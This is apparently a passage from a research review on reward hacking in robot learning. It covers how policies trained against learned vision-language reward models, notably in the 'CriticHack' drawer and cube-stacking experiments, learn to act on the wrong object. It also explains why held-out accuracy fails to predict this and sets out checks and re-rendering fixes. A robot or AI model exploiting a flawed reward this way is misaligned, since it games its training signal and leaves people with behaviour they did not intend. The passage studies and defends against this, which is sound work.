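| Hardest human-safety cases, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Soda handover, position errors | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Banana placement, arm not responsive enough | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

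Over all 60 cases, the faulty verifiers still made the robot slightly better. Safe completion rose about half as much as it did with the accurate verifier, but violations fell only about a fifth as much.

The team selected the cases in the last three rows after seeing the results. In the soda case, successful runs fell from five to one, but with 60 cases and three kinds of error, some drops of this size could arise by chance. In a repeat with 18 runs per case, safe completion on the hardest human-safety cases still fell, from 77% to 64%, but a similar decline in another group was weaker. The verifier's score also fell in both groups, so exploitation may not explain their decline.

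The individual choices are stronger evidence that a larger N selects for the verifier's mistakes. As N increased, the number of actions the robot carried out that the verifier had wrongly predicted to be safe rose from 17 to 50 with the sluggish arm and from 16 to 42 with the overactive one.

The position errors resemble the independent noise in Gao and colleagues' argument, which reduces the benefit of optimization but doesn't reverse it. Over all cases, the safe completion rate with this verifier was 44.5% at N = 75, almost the same as without selection. A visual network's mistakes are less random. If it mistakes a hidden drawer for an open one, it will probably do so again, and a policy can learn to hide the drawer. Khattar and colleagues' results therefore show what selection does with an imperfect score, but not how often a visual network would make such mistakes.

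### How robots differ from language models

In the language experiments, the model chose an answer once, whereas a robot chooses repeatedly and each choice affects the next. An episode in the π0.5 experiments could include 40 choices. Best-of-16 adds a divergence of up to 1.8 per choice, or up to 73 over the episode, while Gao and colleagues reached only about 10 with 60,000 samples. A modest N at each step can therefore add up to far more optimization than the language curves cover.

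Repeated planning can also cause harm even when each choice looks sound. On the plate task, Bakshi and Bose found that plans chosen using the learned reward had better-than-average true returns over the next 20 steps. The episodes still ended badly because the losses came after those 20 steps. On the drawer task, the chosen plans were already worse than average over 20 steps.

A robot's actions also take it to new physical situations, while the language experiments drew prompts from a fixed distribution. In every planning setting except HalfCheetah where hard search hurt performance, the learned reward ranked plans less accurately in the situations that hard search reached than in those the cloned policy reached. A reward can therefore become less reliable during a single episode, even if the policy is not trained further.

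Robot rewards often have far fewer labels, too. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the number of comparisons $M$ and the permitted divergence $K$ together limit the gain:

$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\, K\}} .$$

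Tests with language models, using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, supported the predicted dependence on the number of comparisons, $M$. In the idealized formula, this 500-fold increase in $M$ raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

The formula would be too optimistic for the walking robots. With 2,000 comparisons, $\log M$ is 7.6, but their returns peaked at divergences of only about 1.4 and 1.0. This may be because the full formula counts only comparisons relevant to the current choice, and clips of a robot walking well or badly may be of little use for picking the best of 256 similar plans.

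Robot labels aren't always scarce, however. In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025) generated 20 million comparisons automatically by checking which of two actions was closer to a recorded expert's. They trained a verifier on these comparisons and tested it against V-GPS, an earlier verifier trained by reinforcement learning on recorded data. RoboMonkey's chosen actions kept getting closer to the expert's up to 64 candidates, the most tested, while V-GPS's moved further away beyond 8. This test favors RoboMonkey, because its training labels came from the same measure of closeness. But on a physical arm with 16 candidates, RoboMonkey raised task success from 35% to 60%, while V-GPS reached 30%.

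Finally, a camera shows only part of the scene, whereas the gold and learned models in the language experiments receive the same text. Suppose the robot's arm sometimes hides the drawer, and the drawer is open in 90% of those images from the reference policy. A score of 0.9 is then correct on average. If the open and closed cases take equally long, the exponential tilt multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so the share of open drawers stays at 90%. But if hiding a closed drawer is quicker than opening it, discounting gives the failure a higher return. The share of open drawers can then fall while the score stays at 0.9. More labels from the reference policy would not correct the score, because 90% of the hidden drawers in its images are still open.

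## Acting on the wrong object while task success rises

In *CriticHack* (October 2026), training against either of two vision-language reward models made robots open the wrong drawer more often even as they got better at opening the right one. Luo and colleagues also worked out when this should happen, tested their explanation with predictions made before training, and used it to correct the reward.

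### How the experiment works

The cabinet's upper drawer is already partly open when a rollout begins. If the robot fails to open the middle drawer by the required 54 mm but pulls the upper one out more than 20 mm further, the rollout is a wrong-object failure. All remaining failures form a third group. The simulator's record of the drawer positions, which the reward models never receive, determines each rollout's group.

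The main starting policy was trained only on demonstrations. In 512 test rollouts, it succeeded 17.2% of the time and failed by acting on the wrong object 14.1% of the time.

PPO, the optimizer, needs to know how probable the policy made each action. For a diffusion policy this is hard to compute, because many different sequences of random noise can lead to the same movement. *CriticHack* gets around the problem with a method from *Diffusion Policy Policy Optimization* (2024), which treats every denoising step as a decision of its own. Each step turns a noisy movement $x_k$ into a slightly cleaner one:

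$$x_{k-1} = \mu_\phi(x_k, c) + \sigma \varepsilon_k ,$$

where $c$ is the current observation, $\mu_\phi$ is the network's output, $\varepsilon_k$ is fresh normally distributed noise and $\sigma$ is 0.05. The probability of a single step is then an ordinary normal density. The policy takes five such steps for each short sequence of movements, and PPO adjusts the network that computes $\mu_\phi$.

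The robot receives its reward once, at the end of the rollout. Robometer receives eight frames and the instruction, and the reward is the probability of success it outputs for the last frame. RoboReward-8B's reward is its expected score on the 1-to-5 scale, rescaled to between 0 and 1. In the control runs, the simulator rewards the robot for how far the middle drawer is open, up to the full 54 mm. All runs use the same starting policy, optimizer and number of rollouts.

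### Results in simulation

The table gives the change after training, in percentage points.

| Reward | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| Simulator's completion signal | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Under Robometer, the success rate rose from 17% to 27% during training, but wrong-object failures also rose, from 14% to 25%.

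The difference between Robometer and the control is unlikely to be due to chance. The team repeated the comparison with three more runs of each, and across all eight pairs, the smallest increase in wrong-object failures under Robometer (7.4 points) was larger than the largest increase under the control (4.1 points). The policies moved about equally far from the starting policy, with an average KL divergence per decision of 2.46 under Robometer and 2.33 under the control. Thresholds from 5 to 50 mm gave the same pattern as the 20 mm threshold.

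The published recipe, which Liang and colleagues used for training on a physical robot, subtracts 1 point per step, adds the predicted progress, and ends the rollout once the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of 4,464 drawer rollouts, this threshold stopped 89% of wrong-object failures but only 73% of successes. It also stopped the wrong-object failures earlier, at step 236 of 300 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. Opening the wrong drawer therefore ended the per-step penalty sooner. Those rollouts came from policies selected with Robometer's help, so the percentages may differ for a policy never optimized against it.

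A second starting policy, on a different drawer layout, had already had some training against both reward models. Robometer raised its success by 8.4 points and its wrong-object failures by 3.8 points, while a version of the completion signal given at every step raised success by 13.3 points and lowered wrong-object failures by 1.6. The team tested each policy on the same 512 starting conditions, so they could track individual cases through training. Over five Robometer runs, 302 rollouts that had failed in some other way became successes, and 189 became wrong-object failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-object failures, and 50 wrong-object failures became successes. Most of the new wrong-object failures replaced attempts that had accomplished nothing.

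### Trials on a physical arm

Luo and colleagues then ran seven of the simulation-trained policies on a Franka Research 3 arm, using a cabinet with the same dimensions as the simulated one. These were the starting policy, three policies trained with Robometer and three trained with the completion signal. Each group had 120 trials, in random order within each round, and no policy received further training on the robot.

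The starting policy opened the wrong drawer and failed the task in 8.3% of trials. That rate rose to 24.2% after Robometer training and to 10.0% after the control. Success also rose, from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the control.

The 14.2-point gap in wrong-object failures has a 95% interval from 4.2 to 25.0, so its size is uncertain. Its direction is better established, because each Robometer policy made this mistake 9 to 11 times in 40 trials and each control policy made it 3 to 5 times. The team had also chosen this comparison before the first trial.

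The trials test whether a bad habit learned in simulation carries over to a real robot, but not whether a policy would learn the habit from real camera images. Robometer's scores suggest that it could. They averaged 0.59 for the starting policy's wrong-object failures on the real robot, 0.34 for its successes, and 0.10 across all its trials.

### Why the wrong drawer scores well

The team rescored 3,584 recorded rollouts with different instructions to test whether Robometer's score depends on which drawer the instruction names. With "pick up the cup", the average score of the successful rollouts fell from 0.68 to 0.01, so the score clearly depends on the kind of task. But when the instruction named the top drawer, rollouts that had opened the middle drawer scored higher (0.75) than those that had opened the top one (0.60). RoboReward-8B also scored the middle drawer higher, but by a smaller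 margin (4.91 against 4.83 out of 5).

Subtracting the score under the wrong instruction from the score under the right one would not correct the reward. A success would get 0.68 − 0.75 = −0.07 and a wrong-object failure would get 0.62 − 0.60 = 0.02, so the failure would score higher.

When Liang and colleagues trained a physical robot, they counted 45 false positives from RoboReward and none from Robometer. But the task was to put a bowl on a table, and a bowl looks different from the other objects there, while the drawers of a cabinet differ mainly in position. The mismatched videos and instructions in Robometer's training come from different tasks across the whole dataset, so a network can usually detect the mismatch from the action or the scene, without working out which of several similar objects the robot moved.

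RoboReward also makes mistakes with objects that look different. In an example from *TrustRoboReward* (2026), the instruction is to put an onion in a pot, but the robot leaves the onion on the table and puts an egg on the pot. RoboReward-8B gave this 5 out of 5. The example was chosen to show the advantage of a competing model, so it is weak evidence of how common the mistake is.

Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on failures in which the robot performs the right action on another object in the same scene. Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Robo-Dopamine 2.0*, had already created such failures by editing frames of successful videos. A frame 80% of the way through a success has a progress value of 0.8. If the frame is edited to show the robot handling the wrong object, its value becomes −0.8, below the 0 for not having started. Harmless edits, such as a new background, leave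 the value at 0.8. Their paper predates *CriticHack* and doesn't include its tasks, so it is unknown whether this training would teach a model to tell one drawer from another.

### Why both outcomes grow together

For the main starting policy, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-object failures 0.61. The average across all rollouts was 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18.

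Suppose, as a simplification, that every rollout in a group receives the group's average score. The exponential tilt then multiplies each group's share by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 100%. At $1/\beta = 1$, the calculation is as follows:

| Outcome | Share before | Score | Share × $e^{\text{score}}$ | Share after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 0.326 | 23% |
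| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 0.259 | 18% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 0.823 | 58% |

Successes and wrong-object failures both score high, so both become more common as other failures become rarer. Successes score only 0.03 higher than wrong-object failures, which is far too little to stop wrong-object failures from increasing. In this simplified model, they would rise to about 37% and begin to decline only when other failures had fallen to about 4%.

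In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) had derived the same condition for language models that agree with a user's false belief. Under weak optimization, answers that agree with the belief become more common if they score higher on average than other answers.

Real scores vary within each group, so Luo and colleagues also applied the tilt to each of the 512 starting rollouts, setting its strength to match the increase in reward from training. For Robometer, the calculated increases were 9.7 points in success and 7.2 in wrong-object failures, and the measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. For the completion signal, the calculated changes were +14.3 in success and −2.5 in wrong-object failures, and the measured changes were +14.5 and +1.9. The agreement is only approximate because training can create new behavior, while the tilt can only change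 how common existing behavior is. These drawer calculations also came after training.

If policies act on the wrong object because the reward function scores those failures too highly, lowering the score should help. For the second starting policy, the team trained a small success classifier on outcomes labelled by the simulator. It scored wrong-object failures at 0.05, below the average of 0.12 for all rollouts. Across six policies trained on this classifier, success rose by an average of 15.8 points and wrong-object failures fell by 1.2 points.

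### Predictions for a stacking task

The team put the explanation to a harder test by making three predictions before training. In the task, a robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block. A decoy cube, either blue or almost the same red, was nearby.

The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy. It chose a cube mostly by position, so swapping the cubes usually changed which one it stacked. In the drawer task, a wrong-object failure can replace any other rollout, but here a wrong stack replaces a correct one, so the relevant comparison is between wrong and correct stacks.

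Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from the second of the two positions, regardless of which cube it was, so training with the near-red decoy should favor whichever cube was there. When the second position held the near-red decoy in some rollouts and the blue decoy in others, training should favor the correct cube overall, because Robometer gave low scores to stacks of the blue cube and the policy could not easily choose a different position for each color.

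| Position of the correct cube | Decoy | Score, correct stack | Score, wrong stack | Predicted growth in wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before → after |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| First | Near-red | 0.55 | 0.67 | Yes | 20% → 69% |
| Second | Near-red | 0.73 | 0.52 | No | 18% → 0% |
| First | Near-red or blue | 0.67 | 0.45 | No | 18% → 0% |

All three predictions were correct. In the two placements where wrong stacks disappeared, success rose to 88% and 84%. When the team instead rewarded the robot for actually stacking the correct cube, wrong stacks disappeared in all three placements.

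The second row also shows that the prediction depends on which rollouts are compared. Wrong stacks in that placement scored 0.52, well above the average of 0.34 for all rollouts, so the version of the rule that works for drawers would have wrongly predicted growth. Luo and colleagues avoided this error because they had already worked out how the policy chose a cube. For a policy whose behavior is less obvious, it may be unclear which rollouts to compare.

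### When success falls

If wrong-object failures score higher than successes, success eventually falls once few other failures are left to replace. The second starting policy has this ranking: its wrong-object failures average 0.70 and its successes 0.63. The simplified tilt gives the following shares for the two policies:

| $1/\beta$ | First policy: success | First policy: wrong object | Second policy: success | Second policy: wrong object |
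|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 17% | 14% | 23% | 17% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% | 30% | 23% |
| 6 | 52% | 35% | 45% | 49% |
| 30 | 75% | 25% | 15% | 85% |

In the actual training runs from the second policy, success was still rising when training stopped.

The team did reach the later stage with a more restricted method. They kept the drawer policy fixed and trained only a selector, which chose one of 24 fixed noise sequences for the policy to start from. In two runs with GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares rollouts within small groups, the results out of 64 test rollouts were:

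| Run | Robometer's average score | Successes | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.30 → 0.79 | 12 → 4 | 8 → 54 |
| 2 | 0.36 → 0.78 | 10 → 4 | 14 → 53 |

The selector could only concentrate on noise sequences that already scored high, so it could not learn a better way to open the middle drawer. This makes it a good test of the tilt but a less realistic example of robot training.

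Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 selector runs, which covered both tasks and two reward models. The other reward model, LIV, compares the final image with the instruction. Selecting with LIV increased wrong-object failures in all four stacking runs with a blue decoy, but in none of the six drawer runs. The changes the tilt predicted closely matched the measured changes in rank order, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. As with the drawer calculations, the team used the measured increase in reward to set the strength of the tilt.

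### Scoring the scene with other objects put back

In a wrong-object failure, the policy earns its score by moving an object that the instruction doesn't name. Luo and colleagues therefore remove that movement from the images before Robometer scores them. When a rollout ends, they return the simulator to its state at each of the eight frames, move every unnamed object back to its starting position, and render the image again. The robot and the named object stay where they were in that frame. The method requires no changes to Robometer and no outcome labels.

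If the robot has opened the upper drawer, the new picture shows that drawer in its original position and the middle drawer still closed. On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes hardly changed, from 0.64 to 0.61. Wrong-object failures now score below the new average of 0.27 for all rollouts, so the tilt predicts that they will not become more common.

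Training confirmed this. Three runs on the re-rendered reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same changes as with the completion signal. In the stacking placement where Robometer had raised wrong stacks to 69%, wrong stacks fell to zero and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the Franka arm, the three drawer policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials and succeeded in 18.3%.

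Two controls help explain the improvement. In the first, the team rendered the images again but left the objects where they were. Wrong stacks rose from 26 of 128 rollouts to between 47 and 91, and wrong-object failures on the drawer task rose from 72 of 512 to 133. The improvement therefore came from putting the objects back, not from rendering the images again.

In the second control, the robot received no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. This simpler rule failed on the drawer task because the robot had nudged another drawer in 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes. Training with the rule reduced successes from 88 to 25. With re-rendering, such nudges do not affect the reward.

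For the same reason, re-rendering also hides damage. If the robot knocked over a glass on its way to the drawer, the image Robometer scored would show the glass still standing. In the experiment, the share of rollouts that opened the upper drawer, including those that also completed the task, still rose by 4.7 points, about as much as with the completion signal. Re-rendering could also hide necessary steps. If the robot had to remove a pot's lid before putting a carrot inside, re-rendering would put the lid back on unless someone had listed it among the objects that may move.

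The larger restriction is that re-rendering needs a simulator that records the position of every object. A policy trained this way can run on a physical robot, as the Franka trials showed, but a robot that learns directly from real camera images can't use the method. Where a simulator is available, it can often measure success too, and the completion signal worked about as well as re-rendering on the drawer task. Re-rendering is most useful when the objects are easy to simulate but success is hard to write as a rule.

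### How widely the results apply

The experiments cover two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs for each reward. Luo and colleagues tested RoboReward-8B on only one drawer layout and ran physical trials only on the drawer task. Three or five runs are enough to establish a difference as large as the one between Robometer and the completion signal, but not to estimate how often a similar difference would appear with other tasks and reward models.

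The drawer setup also made the mistake fairly easy to make. The upper drawer was already partly open, and the starting policy pulled it further open in about one rollout in seven. A starting policy that always reached for the correct drawer would be much less likely to develop the problem.

Larger policies can act on the wrong object even before any optimization against a reward. *InstructMove* (2026), a benchmark in which robots must pick out the object an instruction describes, includes an analysis of 18 failed attempts by the general-purpose policy π0.5. In most of them, the robot lifted the wrong object. Optimizing the policy against a reward that overlooks this error could reinforce it.

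## Why accuracy on held-out data does not predict exploitation

Held-out accuracy is an average over a test set, while an optimizer favors whatever scores highest among the behaviors it can reach. A few failures that the reward model scores too highly can therefore determine what the robot learns, even though they barely change the average. Accuracy still helps in choosing between reward models, but researchers have had more success predicting exploitation by testing reward models on the rollouts or plans that the optimizer will choose between.

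### Low error and high regret

Luo and colleagues cite a result from *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) that low prediction error does not guarantee low regret after optimization. *Regret* is the true return of the best available policy minus that of the policy that optimization produces. The result counts against the argument that if a reward function's scores are nearly right, the policy with the highest score should be nearly the best.

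Suppose that out of 1,000 test rollouts, 600 leave the middle drawer closed, 395 open it, and 5 hide the closed drawer behind the arm. The true reward is 1 for an open drawer and 0 otherwise. The network scores the first 995 rollouts perfectly but gives each of the other five a reward of 1.1, so its average error is only 0.0055. The policy with the highest predicted reward hides the closed drawer every time, so its true return is 0 and its regret is 1, the highest possible.

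A low enough error would rule this out. If a behavior $x$ makes up a share $D(x)$ of the test data and the average error is $\varepsilon$, the error on $x$ can't exceed $\varepsilon / D(x)$. Regret is at most the error on the best behavior plus the error on the chosen one, so

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\min_x D(x)} .$$

If the rarest behavior had a 0.005 share of the test data, an average error of 0.0005 would limit regret to 0.2. But a behavior missing from the test data has a share of zero, so the bound guarantees nothing. We can therefore infer safety from accuracy only if the test data cover everything the policy could learn to do.

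More data of the same kind may not help. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) studies rewards that are weighted sums of $d$ known features. It proves that the standard fit to $n$ comparisons approaches the true reward, with an error that shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$. However, this error gives little weight to differences that the comparisons rarely cover. In the paper's four-action example, choosing the highest-scoring action loses at least 0.1 in expected reward for any $n$ above 1. If the policy instead discounts poorly covered actions, its loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The comparisons contain enough information to choose well, but the policy has to account for their coverage as well as the fitted scores.

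Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found large gaps between accuracy and performance in simulated robots. They trained each reward on 52,326 comparisons, using measurements from the simulator instead of images:

| Task | Test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
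| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored these poor policies higher than the good ones, so the rewards were at fault, not the reinforcement learning. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. Moving the spoon further back therefore correlated with bringing it closer to the mouth, and the network learned to reward moving back. The optimized robot carried the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

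### Hard failures hidden among easy ones

A test set can include the failure that matters and still hide it. On the main starting policy's 512 drawer rollouts in *CriticHack*, Robometer has an AUROC of 0.850, so a random success outscores a random failure 85% of the time. Of the 424 failures, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 failed in other ways. The overall AUROC is a weighted average over these two groups:

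$$\text{AUROC} = \lambda\, a_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda)\, a_{\text{other}} ,$$

where $a_{\text{wrong}}$ compares successes with wrong-object failures only, $a_{\text{other}}$ compares them with the remaining failures, and $\lambda$ is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer. Here $\lambda = 72/424 = 0.17$, and

$$0.17 \times 0.539 + 0.83 \times 0.914 = 0.850 .$$

Robometer is good at telling successes from the easy failures (AUROC 0.914) but little better than chance at telling them from wrong-object failures (0.539). Even if every wrong-object failure outscored every success, the overall AUROC would still be 0.76.

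With the second starting policy, Robometer did worse than chance at ranking successes above wrong-object failures. Across 20,992 rollouts from before, during and after training, its AUROC was 0.813 overall but only 0.372 between these two groups. In 13 of the 16 rollouts that Robometer scored highest, the robot had opened the wrong drawer.

Reporting the groups separately exposes this weakness, but even a perfect AUROC for each group would not make the reward safe. AUROC depends only on which rollout scores higher, not on the size of the difference. In the simplified drawer calculation, every success outranks every failure, so each AUROC is 1, but optimization would still more than double the share of wrong-object failures before that share declined.

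Luo and colleagues' experiments that trained only a selector support this point. Across the drawer runs with Robometer, the initial AUROC between successes and wrong-object failures correlated at just 0.10 with the measured change in wrong-object failures. The gap between the average score of wrong-object failures and the average score of all rollouts correlated with that change at 0.80.

Averaging over tasks can also hide weaknesses. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared how three robot reward models and people ranked real rollouts. The models ordered 72–77% of pairs correctly on pick-and-place tasks, but only 52–62% on tool-use tasks (guessing would give 50%). In another example, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been instructed to avoid, yet all three models' scores kept rising. The researchers trained no policies, so these results show that the scores are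 unreliable, but not whether a robot would exploit them.

### Testing on the wrong rollouts

A test set usually contains much more varied behavior than the plans a planner compares, which are small variations on one plan. Bakshi and Bose trained a drawer reward on 500 synthetic labels, and it agreed with 88% of held-out labels. But among the 256 plans that the planner compared at each step, the correlation between the learned reward's scores and the true returns was 0.07. For the walking robot Hopper, the learned reward correlated better with the true reward on the planner's plans (0.66) than on the labelled data (0.08).

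The labelled clips were more varied than the planner's variations, which may explain part of the drawer result. The clips came from rollouts with anything from no added noise to a great deal, so many pairs were easy to order. If the true returns of such clips have a standard deviation of 5 and the network's errors have a standard deviation of 2, both normally distributed, the network orders 88% of pairs correctly. If the true returns of the planner's variations have a standard deviation of only 0.14, errors of the same size reduce the correlation between true and predicted returns to 0.07, and the network orders just 52% of pairs correctly.

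Accuracy on held-out data also failed to predict exploitation when the reward used camera images. A reward that used small camera frames agreed with 87% of held-out labels, almost the same as the reward that used simulator state. But under hard search, the robot opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

The reward trained on 300 human labels was the most accurate, at 97% on held-out pairs, yet hard search with it never opened the drawer. Labeling errors do not obviously explain this failure, since the labeler's judgments matched the true order on 97.6% of the pairs they could decide. The labeler couldn't tell which clip was better in the other 55 pairs, and training treated these as ties.

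The researchers trained new rewards on the same clips to find out whether those 55 pairs mattered:

| Training pairs, in their true order | Runs that opened the drawer |
|---|---:|
| All 300 | 6 of 10 |
| All except 55 chosen at random | 6 of 10 |
| All except the 55 that the person could not decide | 0 of 10 |

Removing 55 random pairs did no measurable harm, so the number of labels was not the problem. The planner needed the order of the closest pairs, which resemble the choices it makes at every step. People also find these pairs the hardest to judge, and agreement on decided pairs excludes them. With ten runs per row, the difference is unlikely to be chance. Even the complete true order led to success only 60% of the time.

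### When accuracy does predict performance

Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between accuracy and policy performance. They measured accuracy by the average error on a 1-to-5 progress scale, on held-out episodes of the same three simulated tasks. They compared an untrained base model with versions from different stages of training, so the rewards probably differed widely in quality. On a physical robot, RoboReward-8B also led to higher success than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 on both tasks, and it had a lower average error on the team's benchmark (0.665 against 0.906). This comparison covered only two reward models, with 20 trials per task.

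These findings are compatible with *CriticHack*. RoboReward-8B ranked first of 22 models on the benchmark and raised success on the drawer task. It also raised wrong-object failures, which a success rate doesn't separate from other failures.

In a language-model experiment, Wen, Lou and colleagues (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. They treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies. Accuracy correlated with the outcomes of best-of-N sampling (0.75) and PPO (0.64), but policies trained on rewards of similar accuracy could still perform quite differently.

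Held-out accuracy is a reasonable way to discard poor reward models. It should predict policy performance best when the candidates differ widely in quality and the test rollouts resemble those that optimization will produce. It is much less useful for choosing among reward models that are all accurate on average but give overly high rewards to different failures. A correlation between accuracy and performance across reward models also doesn't establish an accuracy above which a particular model is safe.

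*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that even with a perfectly accurate reward, policy-gradient training is slow if the reward gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to do. For language models, the minimum training time grows in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance of those scores, so reducing the variance a thousandfold raises the minimum tenfold. Slow learning is different from exploitation, but it also depends on the policy, because the same reward can give clearly different scores to one policy's outputs and nearly equal scores to another's.

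### Checking the starting policy's failures

Luo and colleagues turned their explanation of wrong-object failures into a check with four steps:

1. Run the starting policy once on the evaluation's starting conditions.
2. Label each rollout as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every rollout with the reward model.
4. Flag the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the rollouts they could replace.

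The check took 120 to 512 rollouts in the studies, while one training run took 5,040. For a physical robot, a person could label the videos from the check by hand.

The team applied the check to nine combinations of task, starting policy and reward. The comparison score below is the average over all rollouts for the drawer task and over correct stacks for the cube task.

| Setting | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Flagged | Predicted before training |
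|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | Yes | No |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | Yes | Yes |
| Drawer, Robometer's published recipe | 0.70 | 0.63 | Yes | Yes |
| Drawer, second starting policy, Robometer | 0.70 | 0.34 | Yes | No |
| Drawer, re-rendered Robometer | 0.19 | 0.27 | No | Yes |
| Stacking, correct cube first, near-red decoy | 0.67 | 0.55 | Yes | Yes |
| Stacking, correct cube second, near-red decoy | Below 0.73 | 0.73 | No | Yes |
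| Stacking, correct cube first, both decoys | Below 0.67 | 0.67 | No | Yes |
| Stacking, re-rendered Robometer | 0.01 | 0.55 | No | Yes |

Training on the learned reward produced more wrong-object failures than training on the true reward in all five settings that the check flagged, and in none of the other four. This is a strong record, but the nine settings are not independent tests, because they share two tasks and most use Robometer. The check also covers only failures that someone has defined in advance and that the starting policy already makes, so it would miss a robot that first starts hiding the drawer during training.

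### Ranking the optimizer's own options

For a planner, Bakshi and Bose recommend drawing 100 pairs of its candidate plans, having someone rank each pair, and counting the share $c$ that the reward orders the same way. If the scores and returns are normally distributed, this gives an estimate of their correlation:

$$\hat\rho = \sin\!\left(\pi\left(c - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\right).$$

A share of 75% corresponds to a correlation of 0.71, and a share of 52% to one of 0.06.

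Their reason for testing on the planner's own plans is a bound on how wrong a predicted gain can be. Let $\hat\Delta$ be the gain in average return that the learned reward predicts from favoring some plans over others, and $\Delta$ the true gain. They prove that

$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \sigma_e \, s ,$$

where $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the reward's errors across the candidate plans and $s$ measures how unevenly the planner weights them. An error shared by every plan does no harm, because it doesn't change the ranking. When the planner puts all its weight on one of 256 plans, $s$ is about 16, so errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 could make the predicted gain too high by as much as 1.6. The researchers also use the 100 pairs to set how hard the planner searches.

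A hundred pairs give only a rough estimate. If the true share is 52%, the measured share will typically fall between 42% and 62%, which corresponds to correlations from about −0.25 to 0.37. The result also depends on who ranks the pairs. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked them, the calibrated planner relied too heavily on the reward and opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it barely searched and succeeded in all 10. Both had called about 70% of the pairs ties, so the pairs they did rank were probably the easier ones.

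Wen and colleagues found that taking test answers from the language model they were about to optimize did not consistently make the test more predictive. The quality of the answers mattered more. The most informative pairs matched top answers with middling ones for PPO, and middling answers with poor ones for best-of-N.

### Testing the reward under optimization

Wan and colleagues distinguish three ways to validate a reward model: measuring its agreement with a reference on fixed rollouts, measuring the performance of a policy trained on it, and testing how it behaves under a deliberate search for its mistakes. Average accuracy may be enough for a model that only filters recorded data or ranks finished policies. But a reward model used for training may fail if it overrates even one behavior that the policy can reach.

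Training a policy tests a learned reward more directly than measuring agreement on held-out data, but one good policy may not be enough evidence. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) shows that a reward learned alongside one policy can fail to train a new policy from scratch, and therefore recommends retraining as part of the evaluation.

Wan and colleagues propose nine measurements in all. Six apply to any score used for selection:

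- the number of independent rollouts behind each success rate
- false positives and false negatives, counted separately
- the source of the test rollouts, such as human control or the policy under evaluation
- agreement with human labels, and between the people who made them
- calibration, meaning how closely scores match observed success rates
- the change in error on a type of robot missing from the training data

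A model's accuracy can depend on the source of the rollouts. In one case the survey describes, the same model's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real videos and videos generated by another network.

The other three measurements are for scores that something will optimize. One is a deliberate search for failures that the reward model accepts. Another compares the reward model's errors on rollouts from before and after training. This comparison should count errors over all rollouts, because the model's error rate on one kind of failure can stay the same while the policy produces that failure more often. With *CriticHack*'s second starting policy, Robometer's AUROC for separating successes from wrong-object failures was 0.365 before the policy was trained on Robometer's reward and 0.401 afterward. Robometer had not become worse at separating them, but the robot opened the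 wrong drawer more often.

The last measurement compares the gain in the training reward with the gain according to a panel of other reward models:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}} .$$

If the training reward rises by 0.40 and the panel's score rises by 0.10, the ratio is 0.25, so only a quarter of the apparent improvement appears in the panel's score.

A panel can't detect a mistake that its members share with the training reward. In *CriticHack*, training on RoboReward-8B raised Robometer's average score by 0.057, and training on the simulator's completion signal raised it by 0.062. A panel made up of only Robometer would have scored the two improvements about equally, even though only the policies trained on RoboReward-8B became much more likely to open the wrong drawer.

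## Whether aligning the visual representation with human preferences prevents exploitation

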